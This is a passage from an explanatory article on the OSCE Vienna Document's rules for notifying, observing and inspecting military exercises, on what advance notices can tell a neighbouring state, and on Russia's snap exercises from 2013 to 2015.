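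It is harder to judge from these years how much the rules could restrain a less willing government, because Moscow is not known to have had to choose between obeying them and hiding a large exercise it badly wanted to hold. When the commission asked Barry what would prevent the Soviet Union from accepting the political consequences of a violation, as it had in 1981, he answered "Nothing". But he thought the measures had made those consequences more serious and might affect a future Soviet decision "at the margin".

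## What does the Vienna Document require today?

The edition in force is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, which the Forum for Security Co-operation adopted on 30 November 2011. It requires a state to give 42 days' notice of an exercise of 9,000 troops or more and to invite observers to one of 13,000 or more. Each state must also send the others an inventory of its forces every year and admit a limited number of visitors to check it.

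### How the text grew

The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) lowered the Stockholm threshold for notice from 13,000 troops to 9,000, and the threshold for observers from 17,000 to 13,000. It was adopted after the Soviet Union broke up by 48 states, including Russia, Ukraine and five Central Asian republics.

The 1994 edition added counts of armoured vehicles and artillery to the existing counts of troops and tanks. It also contained a chapter on defence planning, although von Arx dates that chapter to 1999. The 1999 edition added a chapter on regional measures, which encourages neighbours to agree on further steps among themselves.

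After that the text hardly changed for a decade. Von Arx counts five decisions on it between 2000 and 2009, on matters such as the format of notices and electronic data exchange, but none changed the document itself. The Forum adopted nine more in 2010 and 2011, and these account for most of the changes in the 2011 edition. According to the OSCE, they gave commanders a list of topics for briefing visitors and asked states to respect the host's public holidays when planning inspections. They also let a state demonstrate a new type of weapon before deploying it, so that it could save money by combining the demonstration with another event.

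In 2005 the Forum's chair issued a statement supporting voluntary notice of one major activity a year below the thresholds for mandatory notice. An encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*, lists notice of such smaller activities among four decisions that states added in 2012 and 2013.

### The thresholds

Any one of the figures below is enough to create the duty.

| What counts | 42 days' notice from | Observers from |
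|---|---|---|
| Troops in a land exercise or concentration | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious landing, helicopter landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

A state that exercises 8,000 troops with 260 tanks must give notice because of the tanks, even though it has too few troops to reach the troop threshold. The thresholds for notice and observation are the same for armoured combat vehicles and artillery, so an exercise with 500 armoured combat vehicles requires both. Landings have lower troop thresholds because of what the American military calls their offensive potential.

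The Vienna Document keeps the yearly calendar of notifiable activities from the Stockholm Document. A state that plans none has to say so. States must also report as soon as possible if they cancel an exercise or reduce it below the thresholds.

The document also limits how often a state may hold its largest exercises. Again, an exercise reaches a level if it exceeds any one of the figures for that level.

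| More than | Limit for each state |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 300 artillery pieces | Six a year, and no more than three at the same time |
| 25,000 troops, 400 tanks, 800 armoured combat vehicles or 400 artillery pieces | Three of those six |
| 40,000 troops, 900 tanks, 2,000 armoured combat vehicles or 900 artillery pieces | One every three years |

A state may hold an exercise at the highest level only if it has announced it by 15 November of the second calendar year before it takes place. The Stockholm Document already asked states to announce planned exercises of more than 40,000 troops that early, but it prohibited exercises that missed the deadline only if they involved more than 75,000. A state may hold any number of exercises below the lowest level, provided it gives notice where required.

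### What counts as one exercise

The figures apply to a single activity, so a state must work out which troops belong to it. Paragraphs 39 to 41 set out the tests but leave several terms undefined. The most detailed public interpretation of these paragraphs is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006), which explains how US forces should apply the document. It was written for the 1999 edition, but the 2011 edition kept the same rules on these points, with the same paragraph numbers. Other states are free to interpret the terms differently, and no court or committee exists to correct them.

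Paragraph 40 covers activities "in the field", which the Joint Chiefs take to mean outside barracks and other permanent military sites. This includes a civilian airfield or port that an army borrows for an exercise, but not a permanent air base. In their instruction, the Joint Chiefs say openly that this reading protects America's ability to use its European bases as staging areas for operations elsewhere.

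Under paragraph 40.3, a state must give notice when a large enough force arrives in the zone of application or concentrates inside it. The United States does not normally report arrivals from overseas, because its troops land at military bases. Several thousand soldiers could therefore land without a neighbouring state receiving notice. The United States treats the duty as beginning once enough troops leave the base and gather in the field. On this reading, the rule that had seemed to settle the status of Reforger in 1986 applies later than its wording suggests.

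The next test, in paragraph 40.1, is whether the land forces are taking part in the same exercise under "a single operational command". The Joint Chiefs interpret this as one headquarters with authority to give missions to the forces in the field. The headquarters itself may stay in barracks. An exercise series under one name can contain several separate activities, each notifiable only if it reaches the thresholds by itself.

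Paragraph 40.1.1 keeps the Stockholm structural test, which requires a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Under the American interpretation, these brigades or regiments need not belong to the same division. American planners first look for command posts. If a brigade's command post is in the field, they count the brigade as present, even when many of its soldiers have stayed at home. They then count troops and weapons.

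The troop count for an exercise covers everyone in the field under the same operational commander, including drivers, engineers and medical staff. Troops from other participating states also count, but soldiers based in Europe who support the exercise from their barracks do not. If 9,400 troops take part in an exercise and 600 of them run its supplies from their home depot, the count is 8,800. This is below the threshold of 9,000, so the state need not give notice.

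A state must give notice if the force reaches a threshold "at any time during the activity", even for a day. It must do so at least 42 days before the start of the first phase, usually deployment, when the force may still be small. For a concentration of troops outside an exercise, the 42 days are counted back from the day the force reaches the threshold.

Under paragraph 40.2, landings and parachute assaults can require notice however the force is organised. Only troops who come ashore or jump count towards the 3,000-troop threshold, but the notice must also include those waiting on land to support them. In an example from the Joint Chiefs, 3,500 troops cross the beach and 3,000 are already there, so the notice gives a total of 6,500, with 3,500 in the landing. Once the landing is over, the force becomes an ordinary land exercise and the higher thresholds apply.

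Paragraph 41 keeps the exemption from the 42 days for exercises that begin without warning to the troops.

When a state hosts foreign troops, paragraph 39 can require two notices of the same exercise. The host must give notice of any notifiable activity on its territory, even if none of its own soldiers take part. A visiting state must also give notice if its contribution reaches the threshold. If 10,000 American troops hold an exercise in Germany, both governments send a notice. If the Americans supply only 4,000 of the 10,000, only Germany has to send one, and the United States gives Germany the details.

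Work on these messages starts more than six weeks before an exercise. American commands in Europe send their figures to Washington at least 70 days before the start. NATO members see one another's drafts ten days later, and the State Department transmits the final version about 45 days before the exercise. A late change of plan therefore must go through several offices before it reaches the other states.

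### An example: 12,000 troops and 6,000 next door

Northland, from the earlier example, now has an ally, Westland, and the two plan exercises for the same two weeks in September. Northland will field 12,000 troops and Westland 6,000, each on its own territory and close to their shared border. Each force has at least two brigades, and neither has enough tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery to reach the document's equipment thresholds. Southland, which borders both, wants to know what it will be told.

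If a joint headquarters commands both forces and gives them missions in a common scenario, they are one activity of 18,000 troops. If each army commands its own exercise and neither headquarters can give orders to the other's troops, they are two separate activities.

| Duty | One activity of 18,000 | Two activities, of 12,000 and 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 42 days ahead | Both states, for a total of 18,000 | Northland only, for 12,000 |
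| Entry in the yearly calendar | Both states | Northland only |
| Invitation to observers | Yes, while at least 13,000 troops are engaged | None |
| Yearly limits on large exercises | Apply | Do not apply |

In the first case, Westland has to give notice even though it supplies only 6,000 troops, because it is hosting part of a notifiable activity. The two hosts would need to agree on how to receive the observers. If the 6,000 troops in Westland came from a third country, Westland would still have to give notice, but that country would not.

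In the second case, Southland receives notice of 12,000 troops and no invitation to observe. No threshold obliges Westland to report its 6,000, although it might do so voluntarily or under the later provision on smaller activities. Yet the same soldiers may be in the same places on the same days as in the first case. Southland can see most of this from the air, but it cannot see who has authority over whom, which determines whether there is one exercise or two.

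It is hard to avoid some test of whether activities belong to the same exercise. Two armies often train in the same month without any connection between them, and a rule that added up every soldier in the field on a given day would require notice of unrelated training as if it were one exercise. But the test depends on orders and staff arrangements, and the governments that know these details also decide how to classify the exercise.

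Southland could request inspections, but it would need separate ones in Northland and Westland because each inspection covers an area in only one state. The inspectors could count troops and ask commanders what they were doing. They would have no right to enter a permanent headquarters and read its orders, so they would find it easier to show that Northland had 14,000 troops in the field than that its commander was also directing Westland's troops.

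### The yearly exchange of data

By 15 December each year, every state sends the others a list of its land and air forces permanently based in the zone, down to brigades, regiments and air wings. The list is valid from 1 January and makes exercise notices easier to check. For each land unit, it gives the name, superior headquarters, peacetime location, authorised number of personnel and number of each main type of weapon. It includes amphibious units and land-based naval aircraft, but not ships.

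The authorised number of personnel may differ from the number present, and a separate rule covers planned increases. A state must report a plan to add more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for over 21 days, or more than 3,000 to an active division or larger formation. In the 1992 edition those figures were 1,500 and 5,000. States must also report a plan to fill a nearly empty unit with more than 2,000 troops for over 21 days. If the increase was not in the December data, they must give 42 days' notice, unless the troops have no warning. A government that called up reservists to bring its border brigades to full strength would therefore have to report the increase even if it held no exercise.

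States also exchange their plans for deploying new weapons in the coming year. They must share information on their defence policy and military budget within three months of the budget's approval. This information covers all their armed forces, including those outside the zone.

Other states can check the unit data through an evaluation visit to one named unit or formation at its normal location, without giving a reason. Each state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits a year.

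The visit starts with a briefing. The visitors may then see the unit's personnel and main equipment, except at sensitive points, but the commander does not have to interrupt training or stage anything for them. A state can turn down a visit to a particular unit up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total. The Joint Chiefs treat this as a right to postpone.

If a unit is away on exercise when the visitors want to come, the host can take them to see it in the field, or they can insist on visiting its barracks. Empty barracks confirm that the unit has left, which may matter more to a worried neighbour than how many tanks it officially has.

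### Inspections, and how the quota runs out

Inspectors search an area for troops to establish whether a notifiable activity is taking place there, whereas an evaluation visit checks a unit on the list. The Stockholm procedure for inspections is largely unchanged. A host may put off an inspection because of *force majeure*, such as a flood or a nuclear accident, but must promptly explain why.

Inspection requests have become more routine. The Stockholm Document required a state to give its reasons for requesting an inspection, whereas American officials now simply cite paragraph 75 of the Vienna Document, which provides for such requests. This makes an inspection less of an accusation, but the host doesn't learn from the request what worries the other state.

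The inspecting state may invite others to join, as long as the team represents no more than three states. Inspectors may use the equipment listed in paragraph 95 without special permission, but need the host's consent for digital cameras, mobile phones or satellite navigation. The United States refuses all three during inspections of its own units, although the Forum's chair issued a statement on digital cameras in 2003.

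The inspection quota is the same as in 1986. A state must accept up to three inspections a year, but no more than one from the same state. Unlike the quota for evaluation visits, this quota does not grow with the size of the army, and foreign troops on a state's territory do not increase it.

Suppose three states inspect Northland on 20 January, 12 February and 5 March and find ordinary winter training. Northland has now met its obligation for the year, and informs the other states that it has accepted three inspections. When Southland asks in September to inspect the 12,000 troops near its border, Northland can refuse without breaking any rule, and its next compulsory inspection could be almost four months away.

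The quota can run out early even if every state acts in good faith. Each state knows it may be gone by spring, so each has a reason to inspect early, when there may be little to see. A host could also have friendly states use up the inspections it must accept. The chairman's statement at Stockholm about alliances was aimed at a similar problem, but it gives no rule for telling an inspection done as a favour from a genuine one.

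Southland also could not demand an inspection in September if it had carried out the one on 12 February itself, even if Northland had accepted no other inspection that year. It would have to persuade another state to request the inspection and bring Southland's officers as guests. Paragraph 91 allows this as long as no state's guests outnumber the requesting state's inspectors.

With the inspection quota used up, Southland could request an evaluation visit to one of the brigades, if Northland had any of those visits left in its quota. It could also demand an explanation under Chapter III, the procedure for unusual military activity. Or Northland could invite Southland to visit, as the document encourages states to do when others are worried, but Northland would choose the time and route.

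## What can an advance notice tell a worried neighbour?

It is September, and Northland is about to exercise 12,000 troops near Southland's border. Southland has received a notice but cannot demand an inspection to check it, because Northland's inspection quota for the year is used up. Northland could have sent the same notice if it were planning an attack. How much the notice should reassure Southland depends on how risky it would be for an attacker to send one, and on how regularly states announce their real exercises.

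### Why a notice alone proves little

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the general reason for doubting announcements that a state loses nothing by making. In his model, state A decides how much to take from state B without knowing whether B would fight. B can first announce what it would fight for. If B loses nothing by making an announcement, it will make whichever one leads A to take the least, however willing B really is to fight. A therefore learns nothing from it, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent.

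Fearon was writing about states that exaggerate their resolve, but the same logic applies to a state that hides its hostility by disguising an attack as an exercise. If Southland relaxed whenever it received a notice, every attacker would send one.

A state with a plan of attack also has good reason not to reveal it, even if it would rather have a settlement. Fearon's example is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, and Russia might have agreed to one if it had been shown how strong the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining the plan would have made it less likely to work.

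Fearon concludes that a signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks that would deter a state hiding different intentions. By that standard, filling in a notice is not informative in itself, because it takes an honest army and an attacker the same effort.

In a chapter on surprise attack by bombers and missiles in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes an inspection system that catches the guilty from one that lets the innocent prove their innocence. When a government is planning an attack, inspectors have to find what it conceals. In a crisis caused by a false alarm, both governments want the truth known and need a convincing way to show it.

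Even an innocent state cannot expect others to believe it just because it tells the truth. Schelling thought it would have to prove where its forces were, and that they could not exploit their position if the other side held back. Northland's notice proves neither, and the 12,000 troops described in the notice as being near the border could cross it from there.

### What makes a false notice risky

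A long lead time makes it harder to disguise an attack as an exercise. An attacker that gives 42 days' notice has to choose a place, a size and dates before it knows what the political situation will be, and its neighbour then has six weeks to watch the area. A state that only wants to train its army loses little, since it has to plan a large exercise well ahead anyway.

Southland can also compare the notice with its satellite photographs. An extra division, a move into another district or troops that stay after the closing date would show that Northland had departed from its plan. Southland can do this even if it does not believe the stated purpose.

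One of the aims NATO set in October 1983, before the Stockholm talks, was to make it difficult for the Warsaw Pact to comply with the confidence-building measures and still mount an effective attack (Hughes, 2024, *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*). But long notice periods mainly hinder a government that improvises an attack, because one that prepares an invasion for two years can build the notices into its plan.

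Observers can check some of what the notice says. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) recalls that rulers who hated and distrusted each other sometimes deliberately exchanged spies so that authentic information would get through. Invited military observers serve a similar purpose. If Northland is preparing an attack, it has to hide from foreign officers anything that training does not explain.

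Observers still see forces more easily than intentions. Hughes argues that the European rules confused confidence with security, and so directed attention to what an adversary could do instead of what it meant to do. Hosts could also make their forces harder for observers to identify. In 1989 there were complaints that Soviet units exercised under special names instead of their peacetime ones.

A host may restrict observers even if it is not planning an attack. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on monitoring AI, summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that, in arms control generally, the access that reassures an adversary can also show it weaknesses to exploit in a later war. When a host closes off part of an exercise area, its neighbour cannot tell whether the host is protecting ordinary military secrets or hiding preparations for an invasion.

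A state can give stronger reassurance by giving up something it would want in a war. Johan Jørgen Holst, a strategist who later became Norway's defence and foreign minister, described Norwegian policy towards the Soviet Union as a balance between deterrence and reassurance. Norway belonged to NATO but refused to host foreign bases or nuclear weapons in peacetime, and it let no foreign forces exercise in Finnmark, the county on the Soviet border. In the 1960s and 1970s, Norway relied on allied reinforcements to defeat an invasion, so these limits were a real sacrifice. It kept fewer than 6,000 troops in the north, facing about 24,000 Soviet troops on the Kola Peninsula.

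Holst stressed that the restriction on foreign bases held only as long as nobody attacked or threatened Norway. That condition gave the Soviet Union a reason to leave Norway alone, which notice of an exercise would not have done.

### An invented example of a missing notice

A missing notice can change a neighbour's estimate of the risk of attack more than one that arrives. In an example with invented figures, Southland sees a large force gathering across the border and, from general experience, puts the chance of an attack disguised as an exercise at 2%. It believes that states give notice of 95% of real exercises and 60% of disguised attacks. Some attackers send a notice as cover, while others avoid six weeks of attention by sending none.

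Of 1,000 such gatherings, 980 are exercises and 20 are attacks. States give notice of 931 of the exercises and 12 of the attacks, so if Southland has received a notice, the chance of attack is 12 in 943, or about 1.3%. The other 49 exercises and 8 attacks come without notice, so if no notice has arrived, the chance is 8 in 57, or about 14%.

Receiving a notice lowers Southland's estimate of the chance of attack only slightly, whereas not receiving one multiplies the estimate by seven, because notices are missing before 5% of real exercises and 40% of attacks.

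Suppose instead that states give notice of only half their real exercises, while attackers behave as before. Now 490 exercises and 8 attacks come without notice, so the chance of attack when none arrives is only about 1.6%. That is below the 2% from which Southland started. Southland can no longer treat a missing notice as a warning, because the exercising states routinely fail to give notice, even though they have not lied.

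| Real exercises notified | Disguised attacks notified | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack with no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 1.3% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, a notice should slightly raise Southland's estimate of the chance of attack, because attackers now send notices more often than honest states do. A government can create this situation without breaking any rule if it often uses the exemption for exercises that begin without warning to the troops, as Russia has done since 2013. Frequent exercises just below the thresholds have a similar effect. Southland can treat a missing notice as a warning only if it knows a notice was due.

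In the third row, attackers send notices as often as honest states do, so Southland learns nothing from whether a notice arrives. This is a numerical example of Fearon's result. The more strongly neighbours react to a missing notice, the more reason an attacker has to send one. Notices remain informative only if long lead times and observers make false notices unattractive to send.

Even in the first row, 49 of the 57 gatherings without notice are harmless. If Southland mobilised every time, it would exhaust its reservists and might start the crisis it feared. Schelling saw a similar problem with alerts against nuclear attack, because aircraft crews cannot stay in the air indefinitely and an attacker may wait until they have to land. He advised governments to prepare a response they could sustain, even if its peak strength was lower, and to use the time to negotiate.

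For Southland, a 14% chance of attack could justify demanding an explanation, recalling some soldiers from leave and consulting its allies. A broken rule may help it persuade its allies. According to Hughes, NATO also aimed in 1983 to make it easier for allied governments to take political decisions on military action during a crisis.

### When a notice provides cover

A properly notified exercise can also make an attack harder to see coming. Without a notice, trains carrying tanks towards the border would alarm Southland. After a notice, Southland expects the trains, the field headquarters and the extra radio traffic, so they are weak evidence of an attack. In the first version of the invented example, 12 of the 20 attackers have sent a notice. The notice lowers the chance of attack from 2% to 1.3%, which is no reason to stand down, but a tired or hopeful government may treat it as proof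 that no attack is coming.

False reassurance has had this effect in diplomacy. According to Fearon, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended in July 1914 to go along with British proposals for a conference to mediate between Austria and Serbia. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

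An exercise can also help prepare an attack that comes months later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Art of the Possible* describes how Russia massed more than 100,000 troops in Crimea and near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, ostensibly for exercises. Many later returned to their bases, but the infrastructure stayed and supported the build-up before the 2022 invasion.

The usual reply is that observation and inspection exist to meet this danger, because they can provide evidence where the notice is no longer convincing. In the invented example, suppose observers find nothing suspicious at 90% of notified exercises and at 30% of disguised attacks. The chance of attack then falls from 1.3% to about 0.4% if they find nothing suspicious, and rises to about 8% if they find something. A visit could therefore reassure the neighbour more than the notice did, or restore some of the alarm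 that the notice had removed.

The reply is weaker in Northland's case, because Northland does not have to allow its neighbour another inspection that year or invite it to observe. Schelling argued that inspection systems should have more capacity than everyday use requires, because a crisis leaves no time to set up new arrangements. A limit of three inspections a year provides very little spare capacity.

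Observers may also report accurately that nothing is wrong, then leave before the orders change. Southland therefore cannot reduce its defences just because a visit went well. Holst's idea of balance applies here too, since Norway's reassurance of the Soviet Union depended on NATO's deterrence staying credible.

### What each purpose requires

Better information can prevent a war that would start from a misunderstanding, because both sides want the truth known. Schelling pointed out that they can share this interest without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid false alarms and panic, unless one of them had already decided to attack. Preventing such a war requires routine notices and a way for a suspected state to prove quickly that it isn't preparing to attack.

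Writers disagree about the value of confidence-building measures partly because they judge the measures against different purposes. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, says they played an essential role in improving East-West relations and calls them the main means of preventing accidental wars and unintended escalation in troubled regions. Desjardins (2004), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, thinks they have been oversold to governments. She argues that they take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states and can fail just as easily, but achieve less.

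Desjardins's criticism is strongest where states have a real conflict of interest, because correcting their perceptions does not resolve the dispute. Hughes finds little indication that the European regime led its members to trust one another's intentions, but it could prevent some false alarms without that trust. Southland can accept that this September's exercise is only an exercise and still regard Northland as hostile.

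Notice by itself does little to prevent intimidation. Preventing it also takes limits on what a state may do at short notice. Holst hoped that confidence-building measures would stop the great powers' military weight from crushing smaller states' freedom of political choice. The long lead times and frequency limits for the largest exercises come closest to achieving this.

Information cannot reverse a decision to attack, because the attacker has not misunderstood anything, but it may still reduce the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares the aggressor's chance of winning if it attacks first with its chance if the other side does. If the difference is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what they are fighting over, no peaceful settlement can hold without an outside enforcer, because at least one side would always gain by breaking it.

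Suppose, again with invented figures, that Northland would have a 70% chance of winning if it attacked first and a 40% chance if Southland did, and that war would cause each side losses worth 10% of what is at stake. The gap of 30 points exceeds the combined losses of 20, so no settlement is stable. If warning gave Southland enough time to reduce Northland's chance of winning with a first strike to 55%, the gap would shrink to 15 points and a stable settlement would become possible.

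The extra days help Southland only if its forces can use them. Norway, for example, could raise its army to 12 brigades by mobilising its reserves, but it planned to send only two of them to the north at first. If Northland expects to win even against a prepared defender, and thinks the war is worth fighting, Southland will learn what is coming from an accurate notice and a thorough inspection, but neither will give Northland a reason to stop.

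## How do snap exercises avoid advance notice?

In 1986 the CSCE states exempted activities "carried out without advance notice to the troops involved" from the requirement to give 42 days' notice, and paragraph 41 of the Vienna Document repeats this wording. Western officials call such activities snap exercises, and Russian officials call them snap inspections or readiness checks. Northland could have moved its 12,000 troops to the border without notifying Southland in advance, and without breaking any rule, if it had also kept the order secret from the troops.

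### What the exemption allows

A state that uses the exemption must still give notice if its force reaches the thresholds. Under the Stockholm Document, the notice is due "at the time the troops involved commence such activities", in the same written form as for any other exercise. Southland would receive the usual details of Northland's force, but only once the troops were moving.

The Final Act's exemption had covered any exercise arranged at short notice, but states still had to announce the exercise before it started. The Stockholm negotiators limited the exemption to exercises that the troops themselves are not warned about, and allowed states to announce these as late as the moment they start.

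Under a separate rule, the host need not invite observers unless the snap exercise lasts more than 72 hours. After that, other states may observe it for as long as the force stays above the observation threshold, now 13,000 troops. They get little access to an exercise of five or six days, because invited states normally have 21 days to reply. The host has to follow the usual observation programme only as closely as is practical.

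States wanted the exemption because they cannot properly test a unit's readiness if it knows the date in advance. A brigade with six weeks' notice can repair its vehicles, cancel leave and borrow specialists from other units, so its commanders don't learn whether it could fight at a few hours' notice.

Russia had a particular reason to run such tests after its military reforms of 2008 to 2012. According to the Russian military analyst Aleksandr Golts in *Rehearsals for war*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, about 80% of Russian army units before the reforms were skeleton units that needed months to become ready for combat. The government abolished the skeleton units and fully manned the rest, so that some could carry out orders within hours. SIPRI, commenting on a five-day Russian exercise near Ukraine, called it "necessary and reasonable" to test the reformed forces.

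The tests also practised the rapid deployment that a surprise attack requires. Golts writes that Russia could now send 40,000 troops to the Ukrainian border within a few days of an order. In 1999 it needed about three weeks to begin deploying against Chechen rebels in Dagestan.

The exemption does not lift the Vienna Document's limits on the largest exercises. These must be announced two years ahead, which would spoil the surprise, so in practice a snap exercise in Europe should not exceed 40,000 troops or 900 tanks. The figures Russia gave in 2014 suggest that it accepted the limits, though a government could object that they cover only activities "subject to prior notification" and that a snap exercise is not one.

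### Russia's use of it since 2013

Russia began holding large snap exercises regularly in 2013, after President Putin issued a decree on raising military readiness. The table lists the announced size of some of them.

| Date | Place | Announced size | In the zone of application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–31 March 2013 | Black Sea | Up to 7,000 | Yes |
| July 2013 | Eastern Military District | 160,000 | No |
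| 26 February–3 March 2014 | Western and Central Military Districts | 150,000 | Partly |
| 16–21 March 2015 | The Arctic, then much of Russia | 38,000, later 80,000 | Partly |
| February 2016 | Black Sea and Caspian region | None given | Yes |

In March 2015 a NATO spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, counted about a dozen snap exercises over the previous two years. Other counts are hard to reconcile with hers. The Moscow Times' *Armed Forces Conducting Combat Readiness Drills* (2014) mentions at least six in 2013. *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a case study by the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE, gives 20 for 2015. A December 2017 NATO article says the chief of the Russian General Staff reported 24 large ones by that November, and many smaller ones. The totals probably differ because each source uses a different size threshold.

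Some of the biggest snap exercises took place east of the Urals, where Russia needed no exemption because the Vienna Document does not apply. One in the Russian Far East involved 100,000 personnel, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Orders Largest Snap Inspection Exercise of the Year*. Golts distrusts official figures for such exercises. In July 2013 the defence ministry first announced about 1,000 tanks and other armoured vehicles for 160,000 soldiers, then raised the number to 5,000. He calculates that the higher number would have required Russia to move at least 4,000 vehicles from central Russia in two or three days, which he considers impossible. He thinks the ministry exaggerates the size of exercises when it has no duty to invite observers and understates it when it does. If he is right, the announced totals are weak evidence of whether Russia followed the rules in Europe.

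On the announced figures, the Black Sea exercise of March 2013 complied without needing the exemption. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, reported up to 7,000 personnel, about 250 armoured vehicles and up to 20 artillery pieces, all below the general thresholds for notice. A landing or parachute drop by 3,000 troops would have required notice when the exercise began, but RIA Novosti did not report how many came ashore or jumped.

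Sergei Ryzhkov, who was responsible for treaty implementation at the defence ministry, defended the exercise on broader grounds. He said Russia had to give western countries advance notice only of planned events, and "may" notify them of sudden ones when they begin. He was right about advance notice, but notice at the start is compulsory for exercises above the thresholds.

According to Golts, the exercise had a purpose beyond testing readiness. Airborne and special forces moved to the Black Sea coast while landing ships put to sea with marines on board. He writes that Russia followed exactly the same scenario when it seized Crimea a year later.

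### February 2014

At 2 p.m. Moscow time on 26 February 2014, Russia put on alert units of its Western Military District, an army from its Central Military District, and the commands of its airborne forces, transport aircraft and long-range bombers. It sent a notice under the Vienna Document the same day, and so met its duty to give notice at the start of the exercise. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE confirmed the next day that it had received the notice, and asked Russia to explain the exercise's purpose, course and duration. Voice of Russia (2014) reported that, according to Russia's ambassador to NATO, a copy had also gone to the alliance's headquarters.

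It is less clear whether Russia met its other duties. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, said the exercise involved 150,000 soldiers. His deputy, Anatoly Antonov, said that only 38,000 of them fell under the Vienna Document, and for no more than 72 hours. He said these included ground troops, airborne troops and marines, which would leave out sailors and most of the air force. Golts takes him to mean that most of the others were east of the Urals. The rules allow troops to be excluded on both grounds, but other governments had no easy way to check which troops Russia had left out. They also could not treat the whole Central Military District as outside Europe, since Golts's list of units that moved towards Ukraine includes a brigade from Samara, which is west of the Urals.

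A year later a commentary in The Moscow Times (2015) described 38,000 troops and 72 hours as the Vienna Document's limits on a snap inspection. The document sets neither limit, but a force of 38,000 is just below the size that must be announced two years ahead, and after 72 hours Russia would have had to invite observers. *Hybrid Warfare Challenges* lists 880 tanks for the whole exercise, just below the limit of 900, although the 880 may include other vehicles. Russian planners seem to have designed the exercise, or at least its description, to fit the rules.

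The exercise lasted from 26 February to 3 March, well over 72 hours. Russia's claim holds only if the 72 hours are counted from 28 February, when the second stage began. Counting from then is defensible if fewer than 13,000 countable troops were in the field in Europe before that date. If the force had reached that size soon after the alert, Russia should have admitted observers from the afternoon of 1 March.

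Russia's conduct after 3 March is harder to defend. According to Golts, Russia declared the inspection over but left troops near Ukraine, claiming that each unit was now holding its own exercise. Some of these exercises included marches of more than 500 kilometres to unfamiliar training grounds. No single exercise was large enough to require observers. But since 1986 states have also had to give notice of large concentrations of troops outside exercises, and Russia could hardly say that an order had surprised troops who had been there for days. Its best defence would be that scattered units did not form a single concentration.

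The stated purpose was a more serious problem than the timing. Shoigu denied any connection with Ukraine. Golts thinks it is now clear that the inspection was preparation for the operations in Crimea and the Donbas. It mobilised the units and brought them forward. The concentration on Ukraine's south-eastern border was meant to draw Ukrainian forces there and keep them from reinforcing Crimea. A notice has to state an activity's general purpose. If Russia's notice repeated Shoigu's explanation, it arrived on time but misled its readers about the exercise's purpose, which was what they most needed to know.

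### March 2015 and Norway's response

At 8 a.m. Moscow time on 16 March 2015, Russia began a readiness test of its Northern Fleet and parts of its Western Military District. It announced that the test involved 38,000 personnel, 41 warships and 15 submarines. Units from Kaliningrad and Crimea to the Kuril Islands in the Pacific began joining the next day, eventually bringing the total to 80,000 personnel.

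In *Russia Notified OSCE of Snap Combat Readiness Drills* (2015), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Antonov said that Russia had no obligation to inform the other OSCE states, because the numbers stayed within the Vienna Document's levels, but had done so "in goodwill". Unlike Ryzhkov's defence, which relies on surprise, this one relies on the size of the force. It could be correct, because the crews of warships and submarines do not count towards the troop thresholds and part of the exercise took place outside Europe.

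But if at least 9,000 land troops were in the field in Europe under one command, notice was required, not voluntary. If 13,000 were still there after 72 hours, Russia also had to invite observers. The 80,000 total is not enough to determine whether either condition was met. On 20 March the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 ran a headline saying that the Russian force was nine times larger than Russia had told Norway. If TV2 was comparing 80,000 with the number Russia gave Norway, that number was just under 9,000, which would fit Antonov's claim.

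Norway had the most immediate reason to object, because the exercise took place just across its border, but it treated it as routine. Ine Eriksen Søreide, the defence minister, said on the first day that Russia had held several such tests in recent years and that one in the north was no surprise. The head of military intelligence said no international agreement required advance notice of it. On 20 March Søreide said the exercise did not appear to have required advance notice, but added, "But it was large." Norway did not complain to the OSCE.

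NATO StratCom COE finds Norway's response reasonable. Norway was holding its own exercise in Finnmark at the time, with 5,000 troops, the largest there since 1967 by size of ground forces. It had announced the exercise well ahead, and Russia's exercise was probably a reply to it. As a small country beside a nuclear power, Norway also had to weigh deterrence against needless escalation. It still worked with Russia on matters such as fisheries and coastguard patrols, and it could leave the sharper criticism to NATO.

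Norway's restraint may have had a drawback. According to the case study, Russia was possibly trying to make exercises of this size seem normal, which would keep its neighbours' threshold for reacting high. Norway's restraint did nothing to prevent that, and as such exercises become more routine, a lack of notice works less well as a warning.

### The letter and the spirit of the rules

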